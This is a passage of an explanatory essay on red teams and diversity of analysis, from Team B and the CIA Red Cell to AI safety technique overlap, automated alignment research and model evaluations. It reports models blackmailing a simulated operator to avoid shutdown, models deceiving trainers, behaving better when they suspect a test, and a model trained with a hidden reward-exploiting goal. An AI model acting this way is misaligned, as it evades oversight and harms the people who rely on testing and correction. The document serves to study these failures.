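Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described the unit in 2007. The directorate staffed it with its own experienced officers, chosen for creative thinking and respected by the analysts they criticised. These officers wrote papers opposing the directorate's assessments and explored dangerous changes that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Their memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and to the main decision-makers, so the analysts they criticised could not block them. Kuperwasser thought highly of the unit, but he was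 describing his own organisation.

The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack from Gaza took Israel by surprise. Israeli news outlets later reported that its head had sent warnings about Hamas in the preceding weeks. If so, the unit was doing its job, and direct access to senior officials was not enough to change their minds. These reports don't show how often the unit had raised similar alarms before, or how much the warnings differed from routine ones.

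The 1973 war also led American intelligence officials to try to make devil's advocacy routine, an effort Marchio reconstructs from declassified papers. William Colby, then head of the CIA, wanted "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. In January 1974 his deputy, General Daniel Graham, reported that a staff member had played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and asked how to make the role permanent. Graham's staff interviewed current and former intelligence managers and completed a proposal that November.

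Most of the managers opposed a permanent challenger. Some said that analysts should question one another while drafting a paper. Others predicted that a devil's advocate would take increasingly extreme positions, because everyone would know it was an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second assessment that its writers had no reason to believe. Several accepted the idea for cases where the unlikely outcome would be very serious for the United States.

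According to the proposal, managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have a real effect. Colby's initiative never led to a permanent devil's advocate or a required procedure.

### Team B

In 1976, the US government tried using critics who sincerely disagreed instead. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed that the annual National Intelligence Estimate was understating the progress of Soviet strategic weapons. It proposed that outside experts examine the same data to see whether the data supported different conclusions. CIA director William Colby resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed.

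The fullest official account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). Three outside teams took part, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually means the third. Members of the advisory board actively helped choose all three. "Team A" consisted of the analysts already writing that year's estimate, who came from several agencies and held a wide range of views. The outsiders had access to the analysts' secret data but no authority over the estimate. The two sides worked mostly apart and met formally three times after the outsiders had drafted their reports.

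Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team on Soviet objectives. CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists General Graham among those present, so he was now a sincere dissenter. He had earlier asked how to make artificial dissent permanent.

American strategists generally thought that neither side could win a nuclear war, and that each could deter the other by being able to destroy it. Pipes's team challenged the analysts' assumption that Soviet leaders shared this view, and argued that the Soviets were building forces to fight and win such a war. An internal CIA comment, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge that analysts consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic". But it accepted the team's central complaint, that the agencies put too little effort into understanding how Soviet leaders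 thought.

The Senate committee judged the process but declined to say whose estimates were right. It found that the technical teams had been the most useful, with give-and-take between the two sides. It concluded that the choice of members for the team on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome, because they represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. They had also spent much of their effort criticising old estimates instead of writing the agreed alternatives to the current one. The agencies had made matters worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate famous opponents.

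Two senators on the committee defended the selection. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that a team assembled to find out why the estimates had been misleading naturally consisted of people who disagreed with them. Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody could judge the quality of the two arguments without asking which was true. Senator Gary Hart thought the exercise was a political effort to make the estimate gloomier and had intimidated analysts with more balanced views.

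Moynihan proposed judging each line of argument by how well it predicted and explained events. By that standard, Team B did poorly. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had fewer than half that many. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, compared the declassified reports with what became known after the Cold War. He concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate had been wrong, and that its specific corrections had always exaggerated the threat.

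The official estimates were wrong in the same direction as Team B's. A 1989 CIA review found that since the mid-1970s they had generally overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Wallop had a point about the 1960s, when the estimates were too low, but by the time Team B tried to correct that error, the estimates had become too high. Team B added diversity but made the average worse, like the very high third forecast in the example of Krogh and Vedelsby's identity.

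Team B listed an assumption and built a rival account, but did little to specify what evidence would count against that account. The team had found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a non-acoustic system for detecting submarines. It found this hard to understand and suggested that such a system might already exist. If finding a system and failing to find one both support the same conclusion, no observation can test it.

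Moynihan was right that a team needs to disagree with an assumption to attack it well. The advisory board erred by recruiting critics from only one side. A second team of people who thought the estimates exaggerated Soviet strength would have been closer to the truth on the pace of modernisation, and would have had a reason to challenge Team B as well.

The official estimate and the Team B report differed sharply on what Soviet weapons were for, but they reflected the same view of what was worth analysing. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, both concentrated on military hardware, defined strategic power narrowly and contained little about world events outside the arms race.

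The exercise did not turn the 1976 estimate "around 180 degrees", despite a newspaper report, based on a leak, that it had. It may have had more influence on policy. Moynihan thought that within about a year Team B's views had gone "from heresy to respectability". *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, written ten years later, presents the episode as part of a shift in American strategy away from relying on mutual destruction. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still recommends the report for its criticism of how agencies work, including their habit of studying each weapons programme in isolation. Those criticisms can be sound even though many of the team's predictions were wrong.

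### The CIA Red Cell

George Tenet, the head of the CIA, created the Red Cell within days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. The agency staffed it with a small group of analysts known for unconventional thinking. Unlike Team B, they had no common opinion to defend. They had access to secret intelligence and could send short papers to senior officials, but could not change an official assessment.

The Red Cell's memos were meant to provoke thought rather than state the agency's view. A leaked example from 2010 asked what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. This format avoids one objection from 1974, because readers know they are not getting a second official judgment, but it also makes the memos easy to ignore.

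In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no such stockpiles. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in 2004 that analysts had been so sure Iraq had active weapons programmes that the agencies had not used red teams or devil's advocates to challenge the assumption. The CIA's permanent red team, the Red Cell, had existed for a year when the estimate was published. Such a team helps only if someone assigns it to challenge the most important assumption, and people seldom ask for a challenge to something they consider settled.

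A 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to make more use of structured techniques such as red teaming and devil's advocacy. But in a survey of 80 analysts at one agency for *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, one in three reported never using structured techniques.

### Warnings that nobody counts

The three cases suggest how red teams fail, but we can't tell from them how often red teams succeed. Suppose a unit writes 100 memos over ten years, each describing a surprise with a 3% chance of happening. About three will come true even if the unit has no special insight. Investigators will quote those three as ignored warnings and won't mention the other 97.

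The opposite bias is also possible, because successes can go unnoticed. If leaders heed a warning and strengthen a border, and the enemy then decides not to attack, the warning looks like a false alarm. If a red team persuades analysts to correct a draft, the published assessment may show no trace of its work. Secrecy makes such cases harder to count, and those that become public usually involve a disaster or a political dispute.

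Agencies could collect better evidence on how structured techniques affect the quality of analysis, but Artner and colleagues found in interviews in 2014 that none of the agencies they asked about routinely measured this. In a small sample of intelligence papers, those that used the techniques considered a broader range of outcomes. But analysts had chosen when to use them, and may have done so for questions that already had many possible answers. Reviewers also often can't tell whether an author would have reached the same conclusion without the technique.

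A red team could make its record testable by writing down, for every challenge, how likely it and the official analysts each think the alternative is, and what each side expects to see by a certain date. If the red team gives 50 alternatives a 10% chance each and the analysts give them 1%, the red team expects about five to happen and the analysts expect none or one. Counting how many of the 50 happened would show which group had judged the risks better, provided that both had agreed beforehand on what would count as an alternative having happened.

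## AI safety research: whether its techniques and agendas differ where it counts

No known technique can guarantee that an advanced AI system will pursue the goals people intend, so AI safety researchers increasingly plan for their methods to fail. Developers combine several techniques and hope that some will work when others fail. This approach, called defense in depth, is standard in nuclear power and other hazardous industries, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. How much it helps depends on whether the techniques fail under different conditions.

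Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined this question for seven techniques. They begin with an example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in 10 billion, but if the techniques always fail together, using ten is no safer than using one.

Even partial overlap in the causes of failure removes most of the benefit of using several techniques. As an invented example, suppose each of ten techniques fails 10% of the time, including a 5% chance of a condition that defeats all ten, and that their other failures are independent. All ten then fail together about 5% of the time, so the nine extra techniques only halve the risk.

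### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai chose influential techniques that try to make the AI itself safe through its training or design:

- Learning from human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
- Learning from AI feedback: another AI rates the answers, using principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong generalization: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
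- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined results.

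A failure mode is a condition under which a technique may fail to protect. Dung and Mai picked seven that could affect many techniques at once:

- Cost: developers can't or won't accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- Capability jump: AI becomes extremely capable or improves very suddenly.
- Early deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share people's goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate instead.
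- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Dangerous generalization: a model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

In the table, "fails" means that Dung and Mai consider the condition a failure mode for that technique, and "holds" means that they don't.

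| Technique | Cost | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| AI feedback | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
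| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization fail under the same six of the seven conditions. Human feedback fails under five of those six, and avoids the other, collusion, because it involves no second AI. All three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. But adding the other two to human feedback doesn't protect against any of the five conditions under which it fails.

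Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate resists early deception, and representation engineering resists most of the conditions that defeat debate, so together they leave only dangerous generalization uncovered. Dung and Mai know of nobody who has built debate into a leading model, so they recommend research on whether the two techniques are compatible.

I see two further problems with pairing debate and representation engineering. First, if debate takes too many resources, developers will leave it out, and representation engineering, though it takes fewer, doesn't protect against early deception on its own. Second, the conditions that defeat each technique can occur together. A model that deceives its trainers may also be inclined to collude, in which case its deception would defeat representation engineering and its collusion would defeat debate.

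The table is also inconsistent with Dung and Mai's explanations in places. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which would raise its failures from two to four. They also describe capability jumps as a failure mode for Scientist AI, but mark this as unclear in the table. In their discussion, they describe representation engineering as vulnerable only to early deception, although both the table and their detailed analysis also include dangerous generalization. If the discussion were right, pairing representation engineering with debate would leave no gap.

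All the entries are judgments, as Dung and Mai stress, and nobody has measured how often these techniques fail together. The judgments may favour untried ideas. Companies have used human feedback for years, so its weaknesses are well known, while Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few recorded failures partly because nobody has used them to train a leading model. Dung and Mai also set aside techniques that monitor or restrict an AI after training, and these might fail under different conditions. The analysis can cover only failure modes that someone has thought of, so the table would leave out any that all researchers had overlooked.

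### What the field works on

If techniques with different weaknesses exist, at least on paper, we also need to know how much work they receive. The 2025 shallow review of technical AI safety, by the consultancy Arb Research, sorts papers and posts from the year ending in November 2025 into about 70 research agendas. It lists 772 entries, excluding the separate lists for individual companies.

| Approach | Entries | Share |
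|---|---|---|
| Training, steering and monitoring models from the outside | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Groups of AIs, and AI in society | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

Nearly 80% of the entries fall under the first three approaches. Debate has six entries and Scientist AI has two, together about 1% of the total. Dung and Mai say these are the only two of their seven techniques that resist early deception.

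The number of entries is a poor measure of effort, and some work appears under more than one agenda. Iterative alignment, the routine work of training models on feedback, has only 18 entries, but Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people do it full time at the companies. Counting staff instead of papers would therefore make the field look even more concentrated on the techniques that share the most failure modes.

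Agendas that use different methods can rest on similar assumptions. The reviewers guess how difficult a version of the alignment problem each agenda could handle. The versions range from an optimistic case, in which a model's written reasoning reveals what it is really doing, to a worst case, in which models seek power and deceive people from the start. The reviewers give the same label, "average", to filtering training data, monitoring written reasoning, decomposing a model's internal activity, weak-to-strong generalization and red teaming. These are rough judgments by non-specialists who spent about two hours on each entry, but they suggest that the agendas' assumptions vary less than their methods.

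The mix of AI safety research at academic conferences changed between 2020 and 2025. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Interpretability fell from 55.9% to 32.5% of safety papers, while work on robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling rose from about 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

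Agent foundations' share fell because other safety research grew, not because researchers abandoned it. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the conference papers in 2020, or about 35, to 6.4% in 2025, or about 1,290. Of these, about six were on agent foundations in 2020 and about eight in 2025. The conference data leave out online forums, where much of this theory also appears.

Funding could narrow or widen the range of research. Arb Research's review names funders for many agendas, and the same names recur, but it doesn't add up their grants, so it doesn't show each funder's share. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports work as different as making models forget dangerous knowledge, managing groups of AI agents and testing whether models can help with weapons. AI companies also fund research in all three areas, and evaluators depend on some of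 the same sources. A funder that supports many agendas can sustain unpopular ones, but if it misjudges an approach, the researchers who pursue it may have few other places to apply.

The ways of checking results vary less than the agendas do. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, so nearly all of them could miss a harm that no metric captures. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot in which none of the alignment papers examined had independent verification, and none of those on human feedback or the inner workings of models tested the worst case.

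### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers form a second community that studies harm from AI, with different assumptions. They concentrate on harms that already occur, such as discrimination, and look for causes in institutions as well as in models. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two communities work together.

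One study collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and labelled them by counting safety and ethics keywords. It then labelled each author by their papers and linked authors who had written together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of the links connected two safety authors or two ethics authors. The study did not use citations, so it measures collaboration and can't show whether researchers read each other's work.

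The figure probably exaggerates the divide. Co-authors' labels depend partly on the papers they wrote together, so their labels would tend to match even if they had chosen each other at random. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among the authors, which doesn't allow for this effect. Also, 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed label because their papers contained keywords from both fields.

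Other measures show a smaller gap. Five steps along the network connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities, not much more than the 52.9% found with shuffled labels.

The AI safety and AI ethics communities study different harms. Silva and Oduro found that direct harm to society comes up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers. The same division appears in company policy. The frameworks that leading developers publish mostly set thresholds for loss of control and for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Most have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere are partial exceptions. A company could therefore follow such a framework fully without having to respond to large-scale discrimination.

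Some separation may be useful, as in the epidemic project whose teams modelled alone before discussing their results, but only if the discussion happens. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that papers from one field often mention the other only in passing, to reinforce their own argument. It also found that much of the dispute is about how capable AI can become, rather than about moral values. The two sides could agree in advance on tests of AI's capabilities, as in an adversarial collaboration.

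### An attempt to create radically different agendas

In 2022 the AI company Conjecture used its incubator, Refine, to try to create researchers with radically different agendas instead of training more people to work on existing ones. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains the reasoning of Refine's founder, Adam Shimi, who thought that no current approach offered a full solution and that hard scientific problems usually need evidence from many different attempts.

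Shimi saw three obstacles. Established researchers trained most newcomers, who absorbed their mentors' view of the problem along with their skills. Many people wrongly believed they had to know the whole literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. And those who started alone got almost no feedback.

Refine ran from August to October 2022, with five paid participants and funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. Shimi looked for resourceful people with unusual ideas and some understanding of the alignment problem. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about it independently and one was fairly new to it.

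The participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. For the other ten weeks, they proposed ideas, discussed the assumptions and weaknesses of each with Shimi, and then developed or dropped it. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor because he thought a specialist would steer them towards an existing agenda.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 a few weeks after it ended. Of the five participants, two were pursuing their own research, but it wasn't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment.

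Shimi first blamed the recruiting. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their time and money, and for rationalists, an overlapping group interested in reasoning well. The applicants were alike in many ways, and Shimi wrote that there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who could generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes and tolerate the strain of independent research. The programme spent too much time on his own theories and too little on finding holes in existing models of the problem.

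The choice of reading and judges may also have contributed. Before the programme, participants read posts by five established alignment researchers, two of whom were also among the five people who had agreed to evaluate the results.

A score based on five people, with no comparison group, is weak evidence that such programmes can't work. It also came early, before two participants helped start new research organisations in 2023. Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, a small organisation for theoretical alignment research, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel joined the founding team of Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside models during training. It is debatable whether either agenda is radically different, and both people might have done the same without Refine. The programme had other benefits, including about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five participants said they would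 highly recommend it.

Shimi also came to doubt the goal. He argued that creating new researchers leaves the next generation to work out what would solve the problem. He preferred to work on that himself and planned no second cohort.

The PIBBSS fellowship, which began the same year, recruits people who study intelligent behaviour in other disciplines, such as biology and the social sciences, and pairs them with mentors in AI safety. Shimi acknowledged that it had attracted a more varied group than Refine, but wrote that it too had trouble reaching the fields furthest from alignment, especially the social sciences. PIBBSS did not set out to create new agendas, so the two can't be compared on Refine's score, but its recruiting does address the fault Shimi identified in his own programme.

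### When a field settles too early

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2017 for a portfolio of research in which different teams start from different assumptions, because nobody knows how advanced AI will work. Some of the research would be useless, but it would be more likely that at least some of the teams were right.

Others think researchers converge on the same ideas because those ideas are good. Human feedback became standard because it was cheap and made models more useful, and researchers who ignore such evidence may waste their time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some support for this view. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI models with papers that people later published in four areas of research. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the field had not simply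 overlooked those ideas. But experts from the same field might also undervalue an idea that conflicts with their assumptions.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community can do better if some of its members pursue the less promising method. As an invented example, take ten researchers and two methods. With enough people, method A has a 60% chance of success and method B has a 30% chance. The first researcher on a method brings it to half of its full chance, and each additional researcher halves the remaining gap.

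If all ten researchers choose method A, the problem has a 60% chance of being solved. If seven choose A and three choose method B, and the methods succeed independently, the chance is 70%. Yet each researcher who simply wants to use the better method will choose A.

Kitcher pointed out that ambition can correct this. If researchers who succeed share the credit equally, someone working alone on B has a 15% chance of getting all of it, while each of ten people working on A has a 60% chance of getting a tenth. In this example, researchers who want credit end up split seven to three, close to the best split of six to four.

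Two features of AI safety weaken this argument. First, a second method adds little if the same conditions make both fail, as with AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization. Second, Kitcher's incentive requires people to recognise success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that researchers can't safely test whether a very advanced AI is aligned by deploying it and seeing what happens. Until a method clearly succeeds, credit depends on colleagues' opinions, which may draw researchers back towards the popular method.

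Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) examines how a community can abandon the better method by accident. One of his examples is research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected that bacteria caused them, but a 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria were a major cause.

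In Zollman's simulations, each scientist uses whichever of two methods currently seems better and shares the results with contacts. If everyone is in contact, a few unlucky results can lead the whole community to abandon the better method, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. When scientists have fewer contacts, the community takes longer to agree but is more often right, because unlucky results reach only part of it. Stubborn initial opinions have a similar effect. With both few contacts and stubborn opinions, however, the community may never agree on the better method. Zollman concluded that diversity should last long enough to test the alternatives and then end.

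In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that reducing contact between researchers helps only when the problem is hard, for example because the methods are almost equally good or each result contains little data. Much of alignment research is hard in this way, because evidence about future systems is indirect. I think this justifies funding a few unpopular agendas, but not every unusual idea. Neither Kitcher's model nor Zollman's covers a shared omission, because both assume that the better method is already among the options.

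### When AI does the research

AI agents now do some alignment research, and copies of one model might settle on the same ideas faster than people do. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one and shared their findings on a forum. Results were scored from 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers had scored 0.23 after a week, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days.

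The researchers gave each agent a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the people.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study from August, found no such benefit. Teams of five agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures that the researchers had submitted ideas for. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' score was the best of about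 150 attempts.

The agents' ideas varied little. Of the methods proposed to stop a model telling users what they want to hear, 98% trained it on better answers it had generated itself. Of those proposed to stop it seeking power, 95% trained it to prefer some answers over others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which all the agents had read in the same summary. Yet teams that explored a wider range of ideas did not score higher, and giving five agents different human ideas to start from did not help.

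The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict, including their tasks. The hints in April were vague, while the agents in August had to start by carrying out a specific human proposal. On some failures in August, agents switched methods when another worked better, so their convergence was partly a response to evidence. Communication also seemed to help. When the researchers removed the forum, the agents' score on one failure fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement, though this was a single pair of runs.

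Requiring new ideas had mixed results. For two failures, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. The winning methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In a separate, open-ended audit, the novel method scored much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Both studies measured progress on failures that people had already identified and could score. Convergence does little harm there, because researchers can compare scores to decide which method to adopt. A failure that nobody has noticed has no score to improve, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier AI systems. That might reveal problems that follow a familiar pattern, but the model would have fewer relevant examples to learn from when a failure has no precedent.

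Someone also has to decide which research to pursue, and AI models are not yet good at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time.

The way Baig and colleagues built their test limits what a high score would mean for diversity. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so the team kept only preferences that researchers held strongly after discussion, and only pairs with clearly different scores. This made the answer key more reliable but left out many of the cases on which researchers disagree. A model trained to do well on the test would learn the field's common judgment, including any omission behind it.

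Relying on AI for most of the research would also make it harder to know how much evidence there is. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written studies to be more correlated than human ones, because the agents share training data, methods and often an underlying model. Even agents from different companies may not be independent, since their models make many of the same mistakes. A developer who combines the studies into one estimate of safety could become far too confident, even if no single study contains an error.

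Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new model is safe. Ten studies each produce a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend so heavily on the same doubtful assumption that they amount to a single study, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe is 33%. Comparing the studies in pairs may not reveal this dependence. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of results can depend on one another even when no two are correlated.

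## Evaluations of AI systems: different evaluators, similar tests

Ten reassuring results are also worth little more than one when ten organisations get them from the same kind of test. AI companies increasingly ask outsiders to evaluate their models, and critics ask whether these evaluators are independent. An evaluator can be independent in three ways:

- Money and staff: the company doesn't fund the evaluator, own it or employ its people.
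- Access: the evaluator can see what it needs, choose what to examine and publish what it finds.
- Method: the evaluator brings its own tests and assumptions.

An evaluator with independent funding and full access can still miss what the company misses. Suppose a foundation pays a team to test a finished model in the weeks before its public release, and the company lets the team see everything. If the team and the company both assume that the danger begins at release, both will test too late to prevent any harm the model does earlier, while only the company is using it.

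Some evaluators now reject this assumption. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluator Apollo Research, as saying that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls for regular outside assessment of the risks from companies' internal use of AI.

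### Who tests the models

Companies do much of the testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual sequence. A company first tests whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, for example by giving substantial help with weapons. If it is, the company adds safeguards and tests whether they reduce the risk enough.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders can check an AI company's work, apply different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the company lacks. Those who check the work or supply expertise and staff may still use the same methods as the company. An outsider who reruns a company's test can find a mistake in the result, but not a threat that the test wasn't designed to measure.

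Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models, often before release. Other evaluators specialise. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews companies' risk assessments. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, and SecureBio studies biological threats.

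Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. Some companies have since offered more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and said it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but objected that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised. METR now assesses both companies, so a gap in its methods could affect what outsiders learn about each.

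### What the tests have in common

Companies describe their tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describe similar methods.

| Threat | Main tests in both cards | Examples of other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Written questions and red teaming by experts | Anthropic compared people planning with and without the model's help |
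| Cyberattacks | Breaking into practice targets | None of a different kind |
| Automated AI research | Automatically scored programming and research tasks | Anthropic surveyed a few of its researchers |
| Deception and hidden goals | Staged scenarios | OpenAI monitored the model's written reasoning in real use |

Tests for biological weapons were the most varied, and tests for cyberattacks were the least varied. Outside evaluators often added more tests of the same kind. For GPT-5, METR used programming tasks and Apollo Research used staged scenarios.

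Cost is one reason for the lack of variety. A more realistic test of hacking would use serious, unpublished software flaws. One evaluator told Axios that his team would have to buy information about such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Habit may be another reason. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, says that many evaluations measure only performance. They don't measure, for example, how often a model introduces security flaws into the software it writes.

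A more serious weakness shared by staged scenarios is that a model may realise it is being tested. If it then behaves well, it will pass the test no matter who designed it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reported that the model sometimes said it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model behaved worse in some scenarios. AI models also grade many of these tests, and they tend to favour models similar to themselves.

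In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main objection was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught, which suggested that the tests might have missed other problems too.

### Rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both published their results in August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

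Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, mostly in simulated conversations and tasks. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users plan serious harm. Every model, including Anthropic's, sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid a shutdown.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that both followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They did less well than o3 against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

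The exercise looked for faults in the models but did not test the assumptions the two companies shared. Each company had its own money and a reason to look for faults in its rival's models, but neither could examine the other's model internals or training data. Both relied heavily on staged tests. A failure that a model's own developer had missed would have been the most useful result for finding omissions, because it would have revealed a gap in the developer's tests. The companies did not report how often they found such failures.

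In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Their tests might differ more than those of two San Francisco companies whose researchers read the same papers. According to Curi, some people think such reviews are unlikely because the leading companies compete fiercely.

### A blind audit with a planted goal

Anthropic also tested its auditors by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to discover it, as Samuel Marks and his colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers had invented these errors, such as a tendency to give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate.

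Four teams had three days to find the goal. Three teams could examine the inside of the model and search its training data, and all three succeeded. Between them, they used data searches, unusual prompts and interpretability tools. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the goal.

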